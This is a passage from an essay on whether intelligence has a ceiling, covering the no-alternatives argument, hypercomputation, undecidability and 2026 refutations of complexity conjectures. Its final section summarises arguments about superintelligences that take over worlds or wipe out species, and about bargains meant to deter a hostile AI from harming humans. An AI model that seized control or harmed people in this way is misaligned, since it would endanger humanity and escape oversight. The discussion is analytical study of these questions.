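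The size of the effect depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose the theory has either no rivals or nine. If it has none, it must be right and the search must find nothing. If it has nine, it has a one in ten chance of being right.

| Initial probability of no rivals | Probability of missing all nine | Confidence before the search | Confidence after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 55% | 85% |
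| 1% | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | 57% |

In the second row, the failed search makes little difference because scientists began almost certain that rivals existed. In the third, the problem is so hard that they would probably have found nothing even if rivals existed. Dawid and colleagues accept that a failed search may be stronger evidence that a problem is too hard for current science than evidence for the theory. Their proof also assumes that the number of rivals is independent of the problem's difficulty. Herzberg points out this assumption in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) and proves a more general theorem.

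The main weakness is that nobody knows how to set the starting probability of each number of rivals. The theorem holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, provided they are not certain of it. But someone could be 99 per cent sure that there are fewer than ten rivals, and certain that the number is finite, and the average number they expect could still be infinite. This happens if the probabilities that make up the remaining 1 per cent shrink slowly enough as the number of rivals grows.

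Menon (2018) objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the theorem guarantees no more than negligible support, which is too little to justify trust in an untested theory. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the starting probabilities needed for significant support are plausible in a successful field of research. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument* that the proof can convince only people who already accept that something other than data about a theory's subject can support the theory.

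The starting probabilities cannot come from the data that support the theory, because those data would support a rival that no one has thought of just as well, as Dawid explains in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017). Dawid and colleagues suggest using the track record of similar theories instead. If theories in a research programme keep making successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, so a new theory of the same kind may have few as well.

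But it can be hard to say which theories are of the same kind. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, where many theorists have trusted the principle of naturalness. This is roughly the idea that a good theory should not need finely tuned numbers. The principle has had successes, including a limit on the mass scale of the charm quark. According to the paper, these successes all came from a narrow version based on definite facts about the structure of the theories involved, so they do not support the broader version in dispute.

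The no-alternatives argument has a good precedent in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s, physicists thought there was no alternative to it and strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particle it predicts, which it did in 2012. They had much less confidence in any specific model of how the mechanism worked. This matters for limits on computing because those limits may depend on the details of such models.

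A claim that physics is final also goes further than the argument normally does. Dawid and colleagues count rivals that disagree about a given set of future experiments. A theory might have no rivals that differ on what the next few accelerators could measure, but many that differ on what happens at the Planck scale. To support finality, the set would have to include every possible experiment, so physicists would have many more possible rivals to look for.

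### Can a theory show that it is final?

String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, has features that suggest it is final. In string theory, any statement about a distance shorter than a certain length can be translated into one about a longer distance, so there would be no smaller scale at which new physics could appear. The theory also covers every force and has no adjustable dimensionless numbers, so no later theory would be needed to unify the forces or explain the values of such numbers.

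Dawid admits that this reasoning may be circular. If string theory were only an approximation to a deeper theory, that theory could allow new physics at shorter distances, even though string theory rules it out. The argument then amounts to saying that if string theory is absolutely true, it is absolutely true. Dawid thinks it still has some force when combined with reasons to believe that few rival theories exist. The argument can therefore increase a civilisation's confidence, but it cannot justify certainty on its own.

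Even a final theory might not reveal the limits. Physicists have not completed string theory after half a century of work, and Dawid suggests that this chronic incompleteness may be connected to finality. Physicists can study other theories in a simple case by giving an adjustable number a small value, but string theory has no such number. It also seems to have a huge number of ground states, or lowest-energy arrangements. A civilisation could therefore have the final theory for a very long time without being able to calculate what it implies about the best possible computer.

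### Physics that would raise the ceiling

Hypercomputation means computing things that no ordinary computer could, however much time and memory it had, such as whether any given program will ever stop. Whether any physical device could do it depends on the laws of physics.

A traveller could use relativity to save time, though not to compute anything new, by leaving a computer running on Earth, flying away at nearly the speed of light and coming back for the answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that this does not help much because the trip takes so much energy. If the trip lasts a year for the traveller and a million years for the computer, the ship needs kinetic energy of about a million times its *mc*². Doubling the computer's time again doubles the energy, and eventually the ship needs so much fuel that using it takes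 too long.

In some curved spacetimes, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can run for an infinite time by its own clock, while a traveller on a different path can reach, in a finite time by their own, a point from which the computer's entire history lies in the past. Suppose the computer searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and sends a signal if it finds one. If the traveller reaches that point without receiving a signal, the axioms contain no contradiction. No ordinary computer could establish this by searching, because its search would never end.

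In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi argue that general relativity very probably allows such a machine in theory. The best candidate is a rotating black hole, with the computer outside and the traveller falling in. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) points out that tidal forces are negligible in a slowly rotating hole, which answers an older objection that they would tear the traveller apart. Etesi and Németi stress that the answer depends on the physical theory assumed and might not hold in a more general one.

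There are good reasons to doubt that nature allows this. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains that these spacetimes violate a kind of determinism, because the state of the world at one time does not fix everything that happens later. Many physicists suspect that realistic spacetimes never have this defect, an idea called strong cosmic censorship. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) explores how that idea relates to these computers.

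Aaronson thinks the more serious problem is the Planck scale, because times shorter than about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds probably have no meaning. Some proposed hypercomputers would fit infinitely many steps into two seconds by taking one second for the first step and half as long for each step as for the one before. They would reach that limit in fewer than 150 steps. A computer outside a black hole would not have to speed up like this, but its signals would reach the traveller squeezed into ever shorter intervals.

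A small change to quantum mechanics could have equally large effects. Current quantum mechanics is linear, so no operation can make two very similar states easier to tell apart. A quantum computer can examine 2⁴⁰⁰ possible answers in superposition, but if only one is right, the final state differs from the "no answer" state by an angle of only about one part in 2⁴⁰⁰. Daniel Abrams and Lloyd showed that certain nonlinear operations could widen this angle exponentially. If each operation doubled the angle, about 400 operations would be enough to tell the two states apart.

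Such a machine could test every 400-bit design for a mind, provided that each test was short. An ordinary computer could not feasibly do this, and even the best known quantum search would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. A civilisation with the wrong physics could therefore be wrong about which rivals are possible and about which ones it can test.

Aaronson is not convinced that the method would work on real hardware, because operations that enlarge a tiny difference can also enlarge a tiny error. The usual methods of correcting quantum errors would fail. Most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would also allow signals faster than light. But he notes that most specific proposals for how quantum mechanics might be wrong would make computers more powerful.

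Closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that return to their own past, would be another way to solve hard problems. A computer could receive an answer from the future and check it. If the answer was right, the computer would send it back in time unchanged, and if not, it would send back the next one on a list of possible answers. The only consistent history is one in which the answer that arrives is already right, even though nobody worked it out.

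### Is difficulty a law of nature?

David Deutsch proposes the principle that knowledge always requires a process that creates it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson describes a similar principle for computing. His NP Hardness Assumption is that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Solutions to these problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a quick general method for finding them. Finding the best timetable or packing a lorry can be problems of this kind.

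Aaronson's assumption goes further than the mathematical statement P ≠ NP, which concerns only ordinary computers. It also covers quantum computers and anything else the laws of physics permit. He would use it much as physicists use the rule against perpetual motion machines, as a reason to doubt any theory that violates it. It would count against closed timelike curves and nonlinear quantum mechanics before anyone had tested them.

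The principle fits the failures so far. The relativistic traveller needs exponentially growing energy, and the nonlinear computer may have to run without errors, which no machine could do. The physicist Antony Valentini suggested that unusual matter left over from the Big Bang might be used to solve NP-complete problems, but his method requires measuring a particle's position with exponential precision. Aaronson remarks that measurements that precise might let an ordinary computer solve them too.

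Supporters of hypercomputation reply that it is unfair to reject a machine because it cannot exist in our universe. Mark Hogarth points out that an ordinary Turing machine needs unlimited time, which the universe may not provide either. Aaronson answers that theorems about Turing machines can generally be turned into statements about what real computers can do with limited time and memory, whereas it is unclear whether theorems about hypercomputers have any bearing on the physical world.

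In *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, Syropoulos (2008) argues that nobody should place limits on intelligence unless a specific physical law requires them. That seems right, but some of his evidence against existing limits is weak. He treats Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem as an example of a person computing what no Turing machine could, because checking every number would take for ever. A Turing machine could instead search through possible proofs, as people do, and would eventually reach Wiles's.

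Aaronson's case is reasonable, but it rests largely on a failed search. Nobody has found a plausible device that breaks the principle, so perhaps none exists. This has the same weakness as the no-alternatives argument, since the search may have failed only because the problem is hard. Even if the principle is true, it does not set a maximum computing speed. A new kind of matter could compute a billion times faster than Lloyd's maximum without breaking the principle, because a constant increase in speed would not change how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

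### What experiments cannot reach

In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid writes that nobody can expect to test the characteristic predictions of quantum gravity in the foreseeable future. Reaching the Planck scale directly would take particle collisions with about 10¹⁵ times the energy of those in the Large Hadron Collider. A collider with magnets of the same strength would need a ring more than 2,000 light years around, even ignoring the energy that the particles would radiate away. A civilisation might find indirect evidence, perhaps in traces of the early universe, but it could not assume that every important effect had left a trace.

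Parts of the universe may be too far away for a civilisation ever to observe. The philosopher John Earman points out that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer inside them could tell apart, even one who lived for ever. The laws of physics could also be different beyond the cosmic horizon, from which no signal will ever reach us. Different laws there would affect what other beings could be like, but not what a civilisation could build at home.

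A civilisation cannot rely on a systematic method for discovering laws, either. Mark Gold proved that any mechanical method of inferring rules from observations fails to find some computable rule. In *Undecidability everywhere?*, the physicist Karl Svozil explains this by how long a learner might have to watch. Some short programs run for an extraordinarily long time before they stop, and the longest such running time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. A learner that stopped watching too soon could miss a change in behaviour.

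Gold's theorem doesn't prevent a mind from finding the particular laws of its own universe. Svozil accepts that someone might arrive at a complete theory by intuition, but says they could never be sure it was right. A long run of successful predictions would not remove the doubt, because two laws can give the same predictions for billions of years before they differ.

### Questions that known laws may not answer

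Even someone who knew the right laws could not work out all their consequences. Svozil shows that Turing's theorem applies to physics if a physical system can act as a universal computer with unlimited memory. No general method can then predict everything the system will do. If the system is finite, a large enough outside computer could in principle simulate it, but the answer might come too late to be useful.

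In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf found an example much closer to the physics of materials. They proved that no general method can determine whether an infinite grid of interacting quantum particles has a spectral gap, even from a complete description of the forces between neighbouring particles. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material from its lowest energy state to the next, and it strongly affects how the material behaves. Their proof builds a Turing machine into the grid, so that whether there is a gap depends on whether the machine ever stops.

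Any real piece of material is finite, so someone with enough computing power could calculate its properties. But a small sample may not show how a larger one behaves, because the behaviour may change abruptly at a size that no general method can predict. Someone looking for the best possible computing material might therefore know every relevant law and still be unable to work out which materials had the properties they needed.

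Mir Faizal and co-authors went further in 2025. They argued that theorems such as Gödel's prevent any purely computational theory of everything from being complete, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. The second conclusion does not follow. Gödel's theorem limits what people can prove from a set of rules, but a computer can apply rules step by step without proving everything about where they lead. The first is also weaker than it sounds, since a civilisation could know all the basic laws and still have unanswered questions about their consequences.

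### A limit in an unknown place

Vinding argues that there would be a ceiling even if physics still holds surprises, because civilisations would eventually exhaust any hidden potential too. His argument does not depend on present estimates of the limits being right. He adds that the opposite view, that technology could improve for ever, is a stronger claim with less evidence behind it.

This argument is persuasive about computing power, although the hidden potential might be unlimited. A working Malament–Hogarth computer would allow infinitely many steps, and there might be an endless series of deeper theories, each allowing better machines than the last. Neither seems likely on present evidence. Even if one of them were real, intelligence could have a maximum that a civilisation approaches for ever, as real machines can approach AIXI's score.

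But Vinding's reply does not establish where the limit is. It would hold whether the maximum computing speed of a kilogram of matter were the one Lloyd calculated or a billion times higher. A civilisation that had reached Lloyd's figure and found no way past it could be at the limit or at a billionth of it. Unless it had found some sign of the missing physics, its evidence would be the same either way.

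## How often have supposed limits turned out to be wrong?

A civilisation that cannot get past a supposed limit might ask whether similar limits have held. Some were conjectures, which people believed mainly because nobody had found a better method. Others were theorems, which cover every method of a stated kind, including methods nobody has thought of. Several famous conjectures have failed, many of them in 2026, while the theorems discussed below have held under their stated conditions. A civilisation that claims without proof to have the best possible mind is relying on a conjecture.

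### Multiplying large numbers

The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he thought no method could do much better. He probably reasoned that people had been multiplying for thousands of years and would have found a faster method if one existed. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student at the seminar, found one within a week.

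Scientific American illustrates Karatsuba's method with 12 × 34. The school method needs four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method keeps 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 4 = 8, but replaces the other two with a single product, (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, which is the sum of the two missing products. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

The same trick works on the two halves of a long number, then on the halves of those halves. Doubling the length therefore triples the work instead of quadrupling it, so the number of steps grows as about *n*¹·⁵⁸⁵ for *n*-digit numbers. For two 1,024-digit numbers, this cuts the single-digit multiplications from about a million to about 59,000.

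In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that the limit was *n* log *n*. Martin Fürer came closer to it in 2007, and Harvey and van der Hoeven reached it in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2021). But nobody had shown that *n* log *n* was the limit. *Multiplication is at least as hard as transposition* calls it a reasonable guess and points out that the only proved limit for general computers was the time needed to write down the answer.

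In October 2026, OpenAI published a slightly faster algorithm that one of its AI models had found. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new running time as *n* times log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's".

| Year | Who found the method | How the number of steps grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Karatsuba | *n*¹·⁵⁸⁵ |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | *n* log *n* log log *n* |
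| 2007 | Fürer | *n* log *n*, times a factor that grows extremely slowly |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | *n* log *n* |
| 2026 | OpenAI | *n* (log *n*)^(1 − κ), where κ is tiny |

Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı soon raised κ to about 0.0000413 by rearranging part of OpenAI's construction (*Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*, 2026). The gain is still negligible. For a number with 10¹²⁰ bits, Lloyd's highest estimate of what the observable universe could store, it would save about 0.025 per cent of the steps if the two methods were otherwise identical. Even the 1971 method is useful only for very long numbers. According to Communications of the ACM, a widely used software library uses other methods for numbers below a few hundred thousand digits.

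### Sums and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points. Textbook methods take about *n*² steps for the first and *n*³ for the second. Decades of work had produced small savings but never lowered either power of *n*, and many computer scientists came to assume that nobody could.

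*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. These gains are also tiny. If the methods were otherwise equal, the new 3SUM method would halve the work only for lists of at least about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

The assumptions had looked well supported because so many other problems depended on them. Researchers had found ways to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into other problems, so a fast method for any of those would also give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the other problems were hard too. But the conversions also work if one of the problems turns out to be easy, and a single new algorithm sped up dozens of them.

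Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found this algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. It calculates selected entries of a table with *N* rows and *N* columns. Each entry takes about *D* steps to calculate on its own, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. If *N*²/√*D* entries are needed, calculating them one by one takes about *N*²√*D* steps. Don Coppersmith's method, published in 1982, calculates the whole table in about *N*² steps. Claude's algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips operations that contribute only to unwanted entries, and so takes about *N*²/*D*⁰·⁰⁶³ steps.

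The main ingredients had therefore been available for more than 40 years. This was an unconceived alternative in mathematics, which specialists missed even while working on similar ideas. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried such ideas with other matrix methods and failed.

Some theorems about these problems still hold. For example, any method for 3SUM that examines the list only by testing the signs of simple combinations of up to three numbers needs about *n*² tests. The new algorithm does not contradict this, because it converts the numbers into a network and counts triangles in it. People had wrongly conjectured that the same limit applied to all methods.

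A few weeks later, OpenAI refuted an even more basic assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. Aaronson's weaker NP Hardness Assumption could still be true, because a running time can grow more slowly than exponentially but faster than any fixed power of the number of variables.

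### Heat from every logical step

Von Neumann believed that every logical step must release heat, but Landauer showed that only erasing information has to. Landauer also argued that a useful computer could not avoid erasure, since keeping a record of every step would only postpone it until the memory was full. Bennett showed that this limit was wrong too, because a computer can clear the record by running backwards instead of erasing it.

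This correction mattered much more than the new exponents. If von Neumann had been right, Sandberg's planet-sized computer Zeus, which has to be almost entirely reversible, would have to run about 200 million times slower.

### Two limits that held

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on how fast a noisy channel can carry information. If the channel has a bandwidth of *B* hertz and the signal is *S*/*N* times as strong as the noise, its capacity in bits per second is

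*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that some code can make errors as rare as anyone likes at any rate below this, but that no code can do so above it. The proof covers all possible codes, so nobody had to test them one by one.

Shannon did not provide a practical code, and engineers took more than 40 years to get close to the limit. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and three colleagues designed a code that would in theory work within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, using about 0.1 per cent more power than the minimum. When they simulated a simpler version with blocks of ten million bits, it came within 0.04 decibels, or about 0.9 per cent.

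Shannon's limit on data rates depends on the channel, which engineers can sometimes change. In the 1990s, modems reached 33,600 bits per second over ordinary telephone lines, close to the capacity of those lines. Later modems could receive up to 56,000 because internet providers had connected their end digitally, which removed a source of noise and so raised the capacity under Shannon's theorem.

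In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that no heat engine working between a hot body and a cold one can be more efficient than an ideal reversible engine. Such an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ of the heat it takes in into work, where *T*ₕ and *T*꜀ are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold bodies. For 800 and 300 kelvins, that is 62.5 per cent. A more efficient engine could drive an ideal engine in reverse, and the pair would move heat from the cold body to the hot one with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

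Carnot derived his limit on the efficiency of heat engines while believing that heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. Physicists later abandoned this idea, but around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson showed that the limit followed from the second law of thermodynamics. A limit can therefore hold even if the theory that led to it is wrong, which is a reason not to assume that new physics would overturn every limit on computing. Carnot's limit still depends on the second law being correct.

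### When the exact limit is known

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that a linear circuit could not do much better if it never multiplies by a number larger than 1 in size. Each step in a linear circuit takes two earlier results, multiplies each by a fixed number and adds them.

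*An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) explains how the proof works. A determinant is a number that measures how much a calculation stretches volumes. Morgenstern tracked the largest determinant that the circuit's results so far could produce, which starts at 1 and at most doubles with each step. The determinant of the whole transform is *n*^(*n*/2) in size, so the circuit needs at least

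log₂ *n*^(*n*/2) = ½ *n* log₂ *n*

steps. If larger multipliers are allowed, a single step can raise the determinant much further, and the proof no longer works.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. In November it proved that the fewest steps possible in the linear-circuit model is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof combines a faster way to compute the transform with a limit that holds even when a circuit shares calculations among several signals. Morgenstern's theorem still stands, so the faster method must use some multipliers larger than 1. For a million measurements, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would be between four and five times as fast if the two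 were otherwise equal.

Someone whose circuit meets this limit can know that no linear circuit is faster by more than a constant factor. Another linear circuit might be three times as fast, but that advantage could not keep growing with the length of the signal. The proof does not cover circuits that perform other operations, such as multiplying two measurements together.

Conjectures about limits can also be too optimistic. The exponent for multiplying two *n* by *n* grids of numbers cannot fall below 2, and many researchers thought that the best methods would come close to 2. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a more elementary proof of this result. In November OpenAI proved that no method using ordinary arithmetic could go below 9/4. Kasanmascheff mentions a claim by the mathematician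 Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which is incompatible with the November proof.

For grids a million numbers wide, *n*⁹ᐟ⁴ is about 32 times *n*². Before the proof, a civilisation whose method took *n*⁹ᐟ⁴ steps might have thought it could eventually find one 32 times faster, when its method was already close to the limit.

### Small gains can grow

The new exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths may not be the last improvements, though on their own they matter little to a civilisation that only wants to know whether it is close to the frontier. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among *n* points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. An OpenAI model refuted this in May 2026. Its construction raised the exponent above 1 by only about 10⁻³⁸, according to *Dispatches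 from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026). The mathematician Will Sawin soon increased the gain to 0.014, and someone else has since claimed 0.034. The best proved upper limit on the exponent is 4/3, so there may be room for a far larger gain.

The best known running time for the Fourier transform improved just as quickly. Its exponent of log *n* was 1 for decades, fell very slightly in October 2026 and was down to 1/2 by late November. A matching lower bound then showed that the exponent could fall no further. Without such a bound, nobody can tell from the size of the first gain how much more improvement is possible.

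### What would make a fair sample?

These examples do not show how often supposed limits fail, because they are hand-picked and people remember famous reversals better than conjectures that nobody has refuted. Settled cases also over-represent false limits, because a single better method can refute a false limit, while confirming a true one requires a proof that covers every method.

Suppose researchers have conjectured 100 limits, of which 20 are false. They refute 10 of the false ones by finding better methods, and prove 4 of the 80 true ones. Someone who looked only at these 14 settled cases would conclude that 71 per cent of conjectured limits were wrong, when the true figure was 20 per cent.

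Proofs of this kind are rare. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) describes one that OpenAI's paper on matrices contained almost as an aside. The proof shows that when a circuit of ordinary logic gates checks a list for repeats, the number of steps it needs grows faster than the length of the list. All earlier limits of this type had grown only in proportion to the length. The computer scientist Ryan Williams told New Scientist that researchers had regarded such problems as essentially a black hole since the early 1970s.

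OpenAI's October results come closer to a fair sample, because one model attempted a long list of problems. In August 2026, Marcus had complained in *Two critical updates re* that the company reported successes without saying how many problems it had tried, giving "a numerator without a denominator". For the October results, thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results, or roughly 9 per cent if each group counts as one problem.

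Some of these results confirmed limits. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems. Aaronson recalls that many specialists had doubted the conjecture. The model also proved that one type of very shallow quantum circuit cannot determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Another result removed a supposed limit by showing that a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently, given a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most experts had expected the opposite. But people chose the 4,000 problems, and most of them are not about limits. The model's failures also do not show which of the remaining conjectures are true.

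A fairer test would list every limit that specialists believed in at some past date, including obscure ones. For each, it would record how confident they were, which methods the limit was supposed to cover, whether it had since failed, been proved or remained open, and how large each improvement was. Conjectures that depend on one another, such as those about 3SUM and related problems, could not count as independent cases.

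The result would still depend on when the test ended. In 2019 the *n* log *n* limit on multiplication looked like a complete success, because it had lasted 48 years and someone had just found an algorithm that reached it exactly. The result would also depend on who was searching. Several of the limits that failed in 2026 had survived decades of work by human mathematicians before AI systems broke them within months. Even a perfect record of how conjectures held up against human researchers would therefore be a poor guide to how they will hold up against more capable researchers.

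## How should an agent act if greater minds may exist?

Even if a civilisation had proved that it was making the best possible use of its matter, it would still not know that no other being was ahead of it, which is the fourth condition. Another mind could be older or larger, could be running a simulation that the civilisation lives in, or could live under physical laws that allow more computing.

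A rival that began spreading through space a million years earlier, at a tenth of the speed of light, could already occupy a whole galaxy. Anyone running a simulation could switch it off, however intelligent its inhabitants were. Wolpert's limit of one universal device per world does not show who is ahead, because no finite mind can be such a device.

Several writers have concluded that a powerful agent should leave weaker beings alone, and perhaps leave some resources untouched, even when nobody nearby could stop it.

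### Bargaining with an imagined elder

The blogger Scott Alexander put the argument into a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he reposted in 2017. A superintelligence wakes near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago, with the sole goal of maximising a quantity called A. Because the universe is already 12.8 billion years old, the superintelligence reasons that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind. An older one would have an unbeatable lead and no reason to care about A. The superintelligence decides to bargain, but it cannot contact an older one, so it builds a model of one inside its own mind.

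The model elder replies that it once reasoned the same way. Only one superintelligence can be the first, but none knows when it wakes that it is the one, so even the oldest begins by planning its surrender. If two superintelligences arise a thousand light years apart and neither knows which came first, each has an even chance of being the weaker one and losing everything. They can remove this risk if both adopt the rule that the stronger will protect the other's interests, and the newcomer agrees to do so.

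A reader of the story points out that whether this is a good deal depends on how much the agents value extra resources. An agent that values every star equally gets the same average result from an even chance of everything as from a guaranteed half. It would refuse the deal if its chance of winning were even slightly above 50 per cent, unless a war would destroy a lot of what it wanted. If the value of resources grows only as their square root, an even chance of everything is worth 0.5 on average and a guaranteed half is worth 0.71, so the agent should take the deal.

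The elder then demands that the newcomer spare every species that might one day build a superintelligence, and hide all signs of its own activity from them. The newcomer objects that beings who do not exist have no leverage. The elder answers that if it ever does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared its makers. The newcomer gives in, which is why humans in the story see an empty sky.

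This second bargain is much weaker. Another reader notes that an AI considering the bargain already exists, so nothing it does can undo its creation, and that a species it wipes out will never build anything to take revenge. The AI could make peace with existing superintelligences and still prevent new ones. The threat works only if other superintelligences would fight a war that would harm them on behalf of beings who never existed.

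### A pact between universes

Alexander extended the idea in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay published on April Fools' Day 2018. He imagines superintelligences in separate universes that cannot communicate but can predict each other by calculation. A superintelligence that wants paperclips might spare a young civilisation in its own universe if it predicts that one in another universe, which cares about sentient beings, will turn an empty star into paperclips in return. This is acausal trade, in which neither side affects the other and each acts on its prediction of what the other will do.

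Two superintelligences could also merge their goals, which Alexander calls a values handshake. Suppose one wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by replacing themselves with a successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a ratio of 60 to 40. The successor could use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

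Alexander uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to explain why the strong might give the weak more than the weak could win by their own strength. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $5. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1 million, but only if it foresaw that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $5. But before the toss, a person who is sure to pay stands to gain almost $500,000 on average. A strong superintelligence might likewise treat weak ones as equals because it could have been one of them.

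If every superintelligence in every universe reasoned like this, they would all adopt the same goal, which is roughly to satisfy everyone's goals as much as possible in total. Alexander, half joking, equates the result with both God and the moral law. He adds that it might reward good behaviour by copying people into a simulation as they die.

The weakest step in Alexander's argument is his claim that joining the pact is always better than staying out. A superintelligence with very unusual goals would give up control of its own universe for a tiny share in the average. The members would also have to calculate the same average without consulting each other. Alexander gives simpler universes more weight, but as Leike and Hutter showed, weights based on simplicity depend on the choice of reference machine. Two superintelligences that chose different machines could both join "the pact" and pursue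 different goals.

### Fear of punishment and hope of reward

*The Alpha Omega Theorem*, a LessWrong essay meant to persuade a new AI to spare humans, claims in its strong form that a benevolent superintelligence more likely than not already dominates the universe. The new AI is unlikely to be the first, and an earlier one would have had longer to grow. Since humans still exist, the essay argues, the dominant mind must have some use for them. Opposing this mind would be futile, so the new AI should adopt its goals.

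Human survival is poor evidence that the elder wants humans alive, because humans would also exist if the elder were indifferent to them or had never come near the Earth. The inference also leads to implausible conclusions. One reader objects that if human survival shows that the elder wants humans alive, human misery shows that it wants them miserable, and nobody should ever change anything. The author answers that the trend matters more than the present state, and that human life has been improving. By the same reasoning, the extinction of so many other species would suggest that the elder favours extinctions.

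Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, offers a version in which the greater mind has a definite motive. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and together they come to control many galaxies. They could then simulate worlds like ours in which a hostile AI has just taken over, accurately enough that the AI could not tell the simulation from reality. They would give the AI ten real planets if it left the simulated humans alone, and at most a server to run on if it harmed them.

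A hostile AI in the real world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. If *s* is the probability that it is in a simulation, it does better on average by sparing them when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. Suppose half of all civilisations like ours lose control of their AI, and each of the others runs two simulations. There are then two simulated hostile AIs for every real one, and *s* is 67 per cent. If nine in ten lose control, *s* is still 18 per cent.

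Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, objects in the comments that people today cannot bind their distant descendants, who may see no reason to honour the deal. Another commenter replies that the AI would also be unsure whether they would honour it, and might put the chance at one half. That would reduce the two figures to 50 and 10 per cent, which are both still above the threshold, though 10 per cent is only just above it.

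A third commenter points out that a hostile AI that wins can also run simulations, in which it rewards its younger self for ignoring humans. It might have the resources to run more of them than the surviving humans could. Matolcsi answers that the AI would have to spend resources on the rewards as well as the simulations. Some humans would give up many planets to save one inhabited Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one planet to gain one.

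A decade earlier, Bostrom (2014) had suggested using distant minds to influence an AI. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, he looked for a fallback in case nobody could give a superintelligence the right values directly. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Value porosity* describes the plan as a creative use of acausal trade.

### Humility towards a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues for humility without relying on any one kind of greater mind. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists because there are several ways for it to exist. We may live in a simulation that someone is running. The universe may be infinite, or at least large enough to contain many advanced civilisations. There may be other universes, or gods. Bostrom is much less confident about the observable universe, and writes that it is arguably not even likely to contain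 another civilisation.

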